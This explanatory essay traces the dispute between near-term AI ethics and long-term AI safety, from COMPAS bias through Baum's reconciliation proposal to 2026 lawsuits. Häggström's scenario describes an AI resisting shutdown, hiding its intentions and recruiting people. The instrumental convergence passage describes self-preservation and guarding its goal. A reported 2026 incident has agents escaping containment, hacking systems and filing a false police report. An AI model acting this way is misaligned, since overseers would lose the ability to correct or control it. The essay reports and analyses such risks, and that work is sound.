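# The near-term versus long-term divide in AI ethics and safety

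## The two camps: what each argues and how the dispute arose

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers deserve attention. Some want to focus on harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs, caused by systems that companies and governments already use or soon will. Others want to focus on far more capable AI that nobody has yet built, because it could do much greater damage, up to human extinction. The disagreement has roots in the 1960s. It became an open quarrel in the mid-2010s and a very public one in 2023.

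ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) describes a case that illustrates the near-term camp's concerns. In Florida in 2014, police arrested Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, after she and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. She had a record of juvenile misdemeanors. The summer before, Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. A commercial program called COMPAS rated their risk of committing future crimes, giving Borden an 8 (high risk) and Prater a 3 (low risk). Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

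In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the danger of an AI system that outperforms people at planning, persuasion and research, and that pursues a goal its makers did not quite intend. Being switched off would stop the system from reaching its goal, so it would work to prevent that and hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win. This scenario is a prediction, whereas Borden's story comes from arrest records, and much of the dispute is about how much weight to give predictions relative to documented cases.

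### Camps and communities

The near-term camp argues that attention should go to existing AI and AI that people expect soon, while the long-term camp argues for focusing on future AI that could radically transform the world. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute calls the two camps presentists and futurists, and acknowledges that some experts accept both claims.

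The camps roughly match two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and harms from deployed systems, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and deepfakes. AI safety researchers study how to keep capable AI reliable and under human control. They worry mainly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Outsiders easily miss the difference. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted that only months earlier he had thought the two names were more or less synonymous. Häggström recounts that Aaronson had since learned that the communities "despise each other".

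The match is loose, though. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known near-term voices, came to the question as chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, not from AI ethics. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the names also carry hidden assumptions. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it misjudges. A duty to protect future generations is also an ethical claim, which is overlooked when "ethics" refers only to bias and fairness.

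The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have also become less accurate. In 2020 the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI had a median date three decades away. Häggström reports that by 2024 many estimates had fallen to under ten years, and he proposes dropping "long-term". The near-term concerns of bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future.

### From Good's warning to the quarrel of 2023

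In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intellect far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good and other pioneers expected human-level AI soon. When it failed to arrive, the field entered a slump known as the AI winter. Most researchers turned to narrow AI, which does one kind of task in one domain, and the mainstream came to reject more ambitious claims, partly because, according to Baum, they were concerned about their respectability.

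The older worry returned in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, a sober book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, was then producing striking results, which strengthened both camps by making distant scenarios look more plausible and present applications more pressing. The long-term field was still tiny. In August 2015 two of its main institutes each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), and Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research grants.

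The early pushback came largely from people who built AI. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent researchers regarded Bostrom's views as implausible or as a distraction. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". In a comparison that became famous, Ng wrote in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that worrying about evil superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars when nobody has landed there yet.

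Ng had mostly doubted that the danger from superintelligence was real. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, questioned whose dangers get attention. Her New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, called the alarm about superintelligence a distraction from real problems, above all the racism and sexism that developers were building into systems that sort and judge people. This is the distraction argument, which holds that concern about existential risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harms. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom a machine predator might really be the biggest threat, while other people already faced bias.

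In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some researchers who worked on AI's social risks criticised the letter because they thought it focused on speculation while the industry was already causing harm. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise science fiction presented as science.

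A shorter statement in May declared the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. According to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), more than 100 AI professors signed it, along with company executives. One reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that if the executives who signed thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

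Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, had expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but it seemed to him that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, considered machine takeover a greater threat than discrimination but added that discrimination also needs urgent action. People in AI ethics remember the dispute differently. Bristow and colleagues record their complaints that safety researchers had dismissed their concerns as "pet issues" and that companies had punished staff for raising them.

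### The near-term case

The near-term camp can point to measured outcomes, a kind of evidence its opponents lack. ProPublica's reporters obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who faced new charges within two years. The program was right 61 percent of the time. It erred about equally often for black and white defendants, but in opposite directions. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9 percent of black defendants higher risk, against 23.5 percent of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7 percent of white defendants lower risk, against 28.0 percent of black ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the analysis, but that dispute is also about measured outcomes.

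The harm also falls on identifiable people. Paul Zilly stole a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecution and defence agreed on a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS score, the judge rejected the deal and sent him to state prison for two years. At a later hearing, the program's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term by six months, to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the score.

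Critics of the long-term view argue that speculation is a poor guide to action. Ng pointed out that nearly all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and he saw no realistic path from there to a threat to humanity. He thought fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources to a "phantom" instead of preparing for job losses. That claim is hard to reconcile with how little money the long-term field had at the time. His comparison of this fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars is also less convincing now, because it assumes the danger is far away.

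*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) presents a more recent version of the case that doesn't depend on dates. It sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to how the long-term camp ranks them, and in particular to longtermism, which they define as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions. Longtermists usually rely on expected value, which is how good or bad an outcome would be multiplied by its probability. If the outcome affects a nearly endless line of future generations, a 1 percent chance of it outweighs anything that happens only to people now. This calculation doesn't properly account for rights and dignity, because nobody can say how many violations of a right equal an extinction.

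Loi and colleagues also distrust the probabilities assigned to AI catastrophe, because these come from surveys of expert opinion about an unprecedented machine rather than from repeated trials, as with a coin toss. They suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses could erode democracy and leave a society unable to coordinate to stop a catastrophe. They find this route to collapse about as plausible as runaway AI and complain that longtermists pay it far less attention, though they concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research. They propose building accountability now, for example through assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights or tests of whether chatbots mislead voters.

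*Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. Bristow and colleagues explain that talk of extinction advertises AI companies' products as immensely powerful, helps the companies recruit, and lets executives call for rules on hypothetical systems while avoiding questions about copyright, surveillance and pay. The risk may still be real, but the companies' interest in promoting it is a good reason not to let them decide which risks matter.

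### The long-term case

Häggström's account of how an AI could escape human control starts from the claim that machines could be far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world. Evolution produced the human brain by crude trial and error, so it would be strange if the brain were the best possible design. He adds that such machines may come fairly soon, and that nothing guarantees their goals will match ours, since almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence (the orthogonality thesis). Whatever an AI's final goal, it will do better if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps anyone from changing the goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and it explains why the system in the earlier example resists its makers. The AI would not need robots, because it could persuade people to act for it. Häggström admits that the argument falls short of proof,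 but thinks it is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) starts from an ordinary rule of risk management, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers claimed to aim for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has perhaps one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that threatens the whole species.

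Price thinks *Nature*'s editors ignored this rule in their editorial. Dismissing a real existential risk would do vastly more harm than investigating a false one, so the burden of proof lies on those who want to set the risk aside. The editors lacked expertise to match that of the scientists they accused of "fearmongering", and Price calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

One objection Price considers is that the shuttle engineers had objective probabilities and AI forecasters do not. He answers that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers must often work with rough expert judgement because doing nothing is also a choice. Another objection, called Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block any project by inventing a big enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but says it does not apply here, since the probabilities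 that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

That last answer relies on the sort of expert estimate that Loi and colleagues distrust, so the two sides directly disagree on this point. Elsewhere, their arguments address different claims. Price's argument doesn't need endless future generations, because the eight billion people now alive are enough to make the stakes high, so the attack on longtermist arithmetic doesn't refute it. His rule establishes only that people should take the risk seriously, not how much money should go to reducing it instead of to people like Zilly, and Price himself wants a community that works on both.

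Many in the long-term camp go further and count future people. They reason that if all lives matter equally, future lives do too, and there could be far more of those than there are people today. Baum notes the irony that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias can become a reason to pass over racial bias in favour of the far future. Readers who reject that conclusion can still accept Price's.

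The remaining argument concerns time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that for many problems it makes sense to make superintelligent AI safe first and then let it solve them. But in a passage that Loi and colleagues quote, they write that some challenges will arrive before such help does, and that "some solutions need to be started well in advance". Loi and colleagues interpret this as determinism, as if superintelligence were coming whatever anyone chose. However, people can prepare for something without believing it is inevitable, just as they insure their houses without expecting a fire.

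### More than two sides

The field has always included more than these two camps. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) identified at least three extremes: those trying to prevent doomsday, Meredith Whittaker, a firm critic of the industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Andreessen shared the suspicion that talk of catastrophe serves big companies, but he feared a government-approved cartel that shuts out start-ups. Häggström likewise thinks the tension between ethics and safety can't be understood without considering the accelerationists, who want to speed AI up. Bristow and colleagues add security professionals, libertarians, open-source developers and the world outside the rich countries, and observe that people on the political left and right take uncontrollable AI seriously.

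Official attention has also shifted. International AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 Paris summit turned away from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* supported this shift for now, arguing that more urgent risks should get most of the effort, but warned that policymakers must still understand the existential threat as AI becomes more general.

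Alliances now cross the old divide. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, mentions an AI bill that put Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, on the same side as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. Justen also discloses that his employer gets money from Coefficient Giving, a major player in the dispute. AlgorithmWatch complains about the influence of certain funders on AI policy, including Coefficient Giving under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

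## Baum's proposal to reconcile the camps, and its critics

Seth Baum argued for alliances across the divide well before they formed. Baum (2016) sketched the idea in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the full paper appeared online in 2017 and in print in November 2018. He took no side on whether near-term or long-term AI matters more, but argued that the camps could stop fighting over this if enough worthwhile projects served both, because either answer would then lead to the same work.

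### A new dividing line

Baum first asked what motivates people in each camp. His account is an informed impression, based on his reading and his dealings with both camps rather than on a survey.

Baum found two different motives in the long-term camp. Some researchers want to build a machine with general intelligence because it would be a magnificent thing to build, and they accept that their work may have little practical use for years. Others start from an ethical concern for the very long-term future and come to AI as one of several things that could change it. They weigh transformative AI against nuclear war and global warming, and pay little attention to today's AI.

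The near-term camp is just as mixed. Most AI researchers work on existing systems because their profession regards that as good science. The US National Science Foundation judges funding proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, and Baum notes that scientists often treat the second as less important. A researcher who shares that view may think of AI's social effects as someone else's job. Kate Crawford, who called alarm about superintelligence a distraction, is by contrast interested in existing AI because of its social effects.

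Baum proposed a new division that cuts across both camps, between intellectualists, who want to develop AI for its intellectual merit, and societalists, who want to develop it for its effects on society. Societalists can still do technically brilliant work in pursuit of a social benefit.

Baum sides with the societalists. He argues briefly that researchers are not above the law or morality and that everyone has a responsibility to help society. In a footnote, he acknowledges that not everybody accepts this, and he leaves a fuller defence for elsewhere. To show how the debate would change, he rewrites Crawford's attack so that the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism", the celebration of AI as a feat of science. It draws attention away from a single list of problems that includes discrimination, unsafe self-driving cars, military uses and a possible threat to humanity.

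A weakness of Baum's scheme is that hardly anyone would refuse the societalist label. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, which would put it on Baum's preferred side even though it is one of the companies that worry both camps. The scheme also has no place for people who build AI to make money or gain power. That omission was easier to overlook in 2017, when Baum could see the main obstacle as scientists absorbed in AI as an intellectual problem.

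### Three projects for both camps

Baum's simplest example of shared work is technical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes ways AI systems could cause unintended harm. It presents these as problems of near-term AI, but Amodei said in an interview that they were also relevant to long-term AI and that people from both camps had praised the paper. Baum's own illustration, in his 2016 article, compares a drone built to kill terrorists, which should not kill civilians, with a superintelligence built to work on the stock market, which should not physically attack people. In both cases the machine would cause the harm while pursuing a different goal, so a method that prevents such side effects in one might help with the other.

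It is uncertain whether Baum's proposal would help. Stix and Maas observed in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that people disagree about whether failures in current systems are small versions of what more capable AI would do. Someone who thinks the two are unrelated will see less value in sharing the research.

Baum's second project is policy, where he expected work on near-term issues to build expertise that would be useful later. Lawyers who study liability for self-driving cars have to learn how the technology works, and governments that regulate today's AI need staff who understand it. He thought companies' high salaries would make it difficult for governments to hire experts, but hoped that some would take the jobs out of conviction. He also favoured institutions that could last, and rules general enough to still apply as the technology changes, such as a requirement to choose whichever AI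 design is more beneficial to society.

His third project, on which most of the argument depends, is to change what AI researchers regard as normal. He thought that shifting a whole community's expectations would often be more effective than persuading its members one by one. He recommended starting with near-term issues, such as discrimination or the safety of medical AI, because most researchers work on near-term AI and can care about these problems without accepting any forecast.

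Baum gave two reasons why this would also help with long-term AI. First, norms last. What is now long-term AI may one day be near-term, and researchers who are used to asking about social effects would then ask about it too. He compares this to the norms against slavery, racism and sexism, which have endured even though all three evils persist. Second, people who start reflecting on whom their work affects may come to care about future generations, which is how many in the long-term camp came to their concerns.

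Baum calls this a "win-win", but the second mechanism favors the long-term camp. Near-term advocates recruit people, some of whom then move to the long-term camp, and Baum describes no mechanism that moves people the other way. Anyone who believes the distraction argument would count each move as a loss. The first mechanism is easier for the near-term camp to accept, because researchers turn to advanced AI only as it arrives.

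### Looser forms of cooperation

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a more even exchange in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that people worried about the long term should pay attention to present work, because the research directions, policies and collaborations that begin now could significantly affect what happens later. People focused on the present could in turn use the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Each camp would gain something for its own purposes without having to change sides. Baum later published a paper on the period in between, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020).

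Stix and Maas ask for less agreement than Baum does. They borrow the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments could adopt without first settling where rights come from. They would use the method only when there is an urgent practical problem and the underlying disagreement looks intractable, either because nothing is likely to resolve it soon or because people lack the time to argue it through.

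Stix and Maas think AI policy meets both conditions. Ideas about how to govern a new technology become harder to change over time, and if researchers quarrel in public, policymakers may start to treat them as rival interest groups. They support this with cases from other fields. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to agreed policy goals and built links with American officials and Soviet scientists. Their work helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a polarised public dispute in 2003 and missed a chance to promote responsible development together. A few selected cases cannot prove that unity made the difference, but they make it plausible that division does harm.

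Their example of publication norms best illustrates the method. One researcher may fear that criminals will misuse a new language model, while another fears that open publication will eventually help somebody build dangerously advanced AI. Both can support a rule requiring researchers to consider misuse before publishing. Limits on hidden manipulation could likewise win support from people who object to corporate surveillance and people who fear that one generation could use AI to impose its values on all later ones. AlgorithmWatch could back such limits without giving up its objections to longtermism.

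Stix and Maas also describe how these agreements can go wrong. The partners may not know exactly what their agreement covers, so it can collapse when a new question comes up. They may also settle too early on one policy when further argument would have led both to prefer another. The worst outcome is an agreement on words alone. Unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests, a statement that developers should be responsible hides the partners' disagreement and leaves them free to carry on as before. Baum's general rule about beneficial design has this weakness, since a company and its fiercest critic could both claim to follow it.

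A more combative approach unites the camps against a common opponent. Its supporters argue that biased systems and runaway superintelligence both come from a few powerful companies that make decisions for everyone and answer to almost nobody. On this view, the camps should slow the companies down and subject them to public scrutiny, even if they disagree about whether today's models are crude text predictors or close to superintelligence. The near-term camp would contribute its analysis of corporate power, and the long-term camp its sense of urgency.

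This approach addresses the commercial motives that Baum's scheme leaves out, but it attributes too much to them. A Wisconsin judge used a COMPAS score to justify sending Paul Zilly to prison, and public control of the software would not by itself have stopped the judge. A government laboratory with excellent oversight could still build a machine that pursues the wrong goal. Broad coalitions can also make people less candid, because members may keep quiet about ideas their allies find strange.

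### Bender's objection, and conflicts over money

The linguist Emily Bender questions whether the camps Baum proposed to reconcile were ever united. She wrote *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (Bender, 2023) in response to journalists who had asked her about the split between AI safety and AI ethics. In the opening passage, which OODA Loop reposted, she argued that a schism is a break in something that was once whole, so the word implies that the two groups used to be one.

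The common origin in Baum's history is the origin of AI research as a whole. ProPublica's reporters were not breaking away from a movement worried about superintelligence when they investigated COMPAS. Bender's point is therefore a fair correction to the idea that the two camps split from a single movement. It barely weakens Baum's practical proposal, though, because people with no shared past can still work together.

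Her description of the two sides is a bigger problem for Baum's proposal. She wrote that one side's fears come from "fantasies" of all-powerful AI, while the other addresses "actual harms". Baum's plan works best if each camp considers the other's concern legitimate, or at least harmless. Someone who regards AI takeover as a fantasy will see publicity for it as harmful, even when it accompanies a useful project. The approach of Stix and Maas is less vulnerable to this objection, since a person can support a law against AI disinformation without accepting any claim about superintelligence.

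Cooperation is also harder when both camps want the same money. Suppose a foundation has $10 million, enough to pay for audits of software that decides welfare claims or for research on AI systems that conceal their goals, but not both. The foundation can't use Baum's three projects to decide between them.

Baum's likely reply is in the paper, where he expected societalists to go on disagreeing about which effects matter most and called this normal ethical and political debate. He wrote that conventional politics deals with disagreement through "aligned interests, quid pro quo, and compromise", and thought people concerned about AI could do the same. The foundation might split the money, or one camp might support the other's project this year in return for help next year. This is sensible advice, but the result of bargaining depends on each side's money and influence, so a small group that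 already thinks rich funders have distorted AI policy has little reason to expect a fair deal.

### The prediction about lasting norms in 2026

Baum's first mechanism implies that people who care about near-term harms will turn their attention to advanced AI as it gets closer. The consumer group Public Citizen has done roughly that. In October and November 2025, it urged the US government to suspend its use of the chatbot Grok over accuracy and bias, demanded the withdrawal of OpenAI's video tool Sora 2, and launched a tracker of state laws on AI in health coverage decisions. On 12 November 2026, it joined three other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want a California court to block further development of the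 most advanced models.

Hetzscholdt (2026) explains in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that the order the nonprofits seek would forbid the companies to develop or deploy systems more capable than their best ones on the day of the filing. It would also forbid AI systems to conduct or direct research into more capable AI on their own.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) combines harms that have already happened with much larger ones that the plaintiffs fear. It begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to discover the incident. The plaintiffs add that other agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government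 healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. They then turn to AI-driven cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and extinction, and quote warnings from the companies' leaders.

Their legal argument covers both groups of harms. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

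- having AI systems build better versions of themselves, round after round (recursive self-improvement)
- trying to build AI that matches or outdoes people at most kinds of thinking
- releasing advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that can slip out of its makers' control

Discrimination, surveillance and job losses are not on the list. Public Citizen's press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), likewise emphasises bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline. The present harms in this case are therefore mostly early examples of what the long-term camp has warned about. Even if the lawsuit succeeded completely, a tool like COMPAS would remain in use.

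All this fits Baum's first mechanism. Public Citizen was already campaigning against biased chatbots, and it took up loss of control once it could cite real incidents. There is less support for his second, because the plaintiffs open with dangers to people alive today and do not rely on duties to future generations.

However, Baum was writing about AI researchers, and Public Citizen is an outside pressure group. Inside the companies, Dario Amodei's career is an awkward case for Baum. Amodei led the 2016 paper that Baum cited as work both camps could support. He now runs Anthropic, one of the defendants, and the plaintiffs quote his estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". He is clearly still concerned about AI's effects, but he continues to build frontier AI. Baum assumed that researchers who try to benefit society generally succeed. In this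 case, people on both sides could call themselves societalists, but they disagree about whether the work should continue.

The lawsuit also bears on budgets. ABC News reports that the plaintiffs claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. They had a legal reason to claim this, since California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. If the claim is accurate, though, attention to frontier AI has already displaced other projects at these groups.

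Other lawsuits from 2026 bring the two concerns closer together. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that eight more states sued in October, alleging that the chatbot had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Those states want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. The states can seek both without deciding whether a teenager's death or an uncontrolled AI system is the more important problem. This approach is close to what Stix and Maas recommended.

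Unions and religious groups have also allied with the long-term camp. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. The declaration calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Coalitions this broad are vulnerable to the sudden breakdown that Stix and Maas describe. For example, if a court froze frontier development, people worried about extinction might accept new models once companies could show that the models were controllable, but a union worried about its members' jobs might still object.

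## Four questions hidden in "near-term" and "long-term"

The nonprofits that sued AI companies in November 2026 complained about both past computer break-ins and the risk of extinction. Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes such a complaint well. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the two labels combine several separate questions. They accepted that researchers have different priorities, but thought the labels describe those differences badly.

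### Definitions that mix criteria

Their main example comes from Miles Brundage, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* in 2017. Brundage defined short-term issues (his word for near-term) as those "society is grappling with today", such as liability for driverless cars. He defined long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. Because the first definition concerns dates and the second concerns technology, a problem can meet both, such as one that an advanced system is already causing. It can also meet neither, such as one that today's software causes but that appears only in twenty years.

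Other writers mix criteria. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described near-term challenges as immediate and long-term ones as less certain. Edward Parson and colleagues contrasted applications that exist or will soon exist with "the existential risks of extreme AI advances", which adds the size of the harm as a criterion. Baum's definitions are more consistent, since both refer to the kind of AI that deserves attention.

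Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that each label covers a cluster of issues. Near-term issues tend to arise now or soon, come from current or foreseeable systems, vary in size, and mostly have immediate consequences. Long-term issues tend to arise far in the future, come from large advances in AI, and could cause severe damage with very long-lasting consequences.

The clusters hide differences within each camp. One person may study present-day AI out of a duty to people alive now, another because advanced AI seems too distant or unpredictable, and a third because today's problems seem as serious as any future ones. They look alike now, but if advanced AI suddenly seemed close, the second would have a reason to switch, while the other two might not. Members of the long-term camp also disagree about why the risks from advanced AI matter most and what to do about them today.

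### Etzioni's survey

Prunkl and Whittlestone also think the labels lead people to misread their opponents, and they cite a dispute from 2016. That September, Oren Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, sent 193 of its fellows one question on Etzioni's behalf, asking when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

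The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Nick Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was criticising, had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Bostrom had also written that it was "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was near. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's logic would also have people ignore climate change.

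Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret Etzioni and Bostrom as really disagreeing about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already. Etzioni's other remarks support this interpretation. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, but was not urgent.

It is less clear that the labels caused the misunderstanding. Bostrom's disclaimer was in the book, and a careful reader could have found it whatever anyone called the two camps. Hostility probably also played a part. Etzioni later apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

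### The four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two labels with four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study AI's immediate effects on society or possible effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to study effects that are fairly certain and well understood or more speculative ones.
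- **Extremity:** whether to study effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree. Capabilities and impacts both concern time, so "near-term" could refer to either. Certainty and extremity are more like motives. A researcher may study current AI because its harms are well documented, or advanced AI because its harms could be enormous.

The paper plots the two time dimensions as axes, with capabilities increasing from left to right and impacts going from immediate at the bottom to distant at the top. It places AI Now, a New York University institute that studies the social effects of deployed AI, in the bottom left corner. It places Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI mostly along the top, from left to right. The Centre belonged to an institute known for its long-term focus, but its position on the plot indicates that it also studied existing systems,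 which the labels "near-term" and "long-term" would not have shown.

Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their work in the upper left, where current or slightly better systems have effects that reach far into the future. They chose this area because others had neglected it. They ask, for example, whether injustices from today's algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that need large amounts of data are changing what people expect of privacy.

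The University of Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative makes a practical case for looking 5 to 15 years ahead in *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*. People who deal only with present harms tend to react after the damage. Algorithmic bias, for instance, became widely accepted as a problem only after publicised failures such as racial bias in risk scores. People who think only about human-level AI have little to guide today's decisions. Together, these problems are a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change once they are obvious. Baum also took up this middle range in his 2020 paper on medium-term AI.

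Longtermists may doubt that anything important lies in the upper left. When they call an effect long-lasting, they often mean that it lasts centuries or even millions of years, and it is hard to see how a biased algorithm would still matter after that long. If Prunkl and Whittlestone mean decades, a longtermist could accept everything they write about inequality and privacy and still give it little attention. To change that longtermist's mind, someone would have to explain plausibly how ordinary harms become permanent.

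### Gradual collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) offers such an account. Most writers on existential risk have imagined what she calls a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system does irreversible damage in one abrupt event. In her accumulative alternative, smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust over the years, and each makes the next harder to absorb. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

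Her illustration takes place in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has taught people to censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust what they read or hear. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

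One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how a collapse could spread, but her hypothesis also requires the collapse to be permanent, and the world's economies recovered. She sees no inherent reason to think her hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one, though she wants computer simulations to test it further.

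Even as a conjecture, the hypothesis undermines a common way to divide the subject. Kasirzadeh quotes Geoffrey Hinton saying that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on biased facial analysis, because Gebru's are not "existentially serious". If social harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, nobody can sort the two kinds of risk in advance by looking at each harm alone. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) builds on this idea and suggests that AI ethics and safety researchers could treat present bias and future loss of control as points on one continuum of people losing power and agency.

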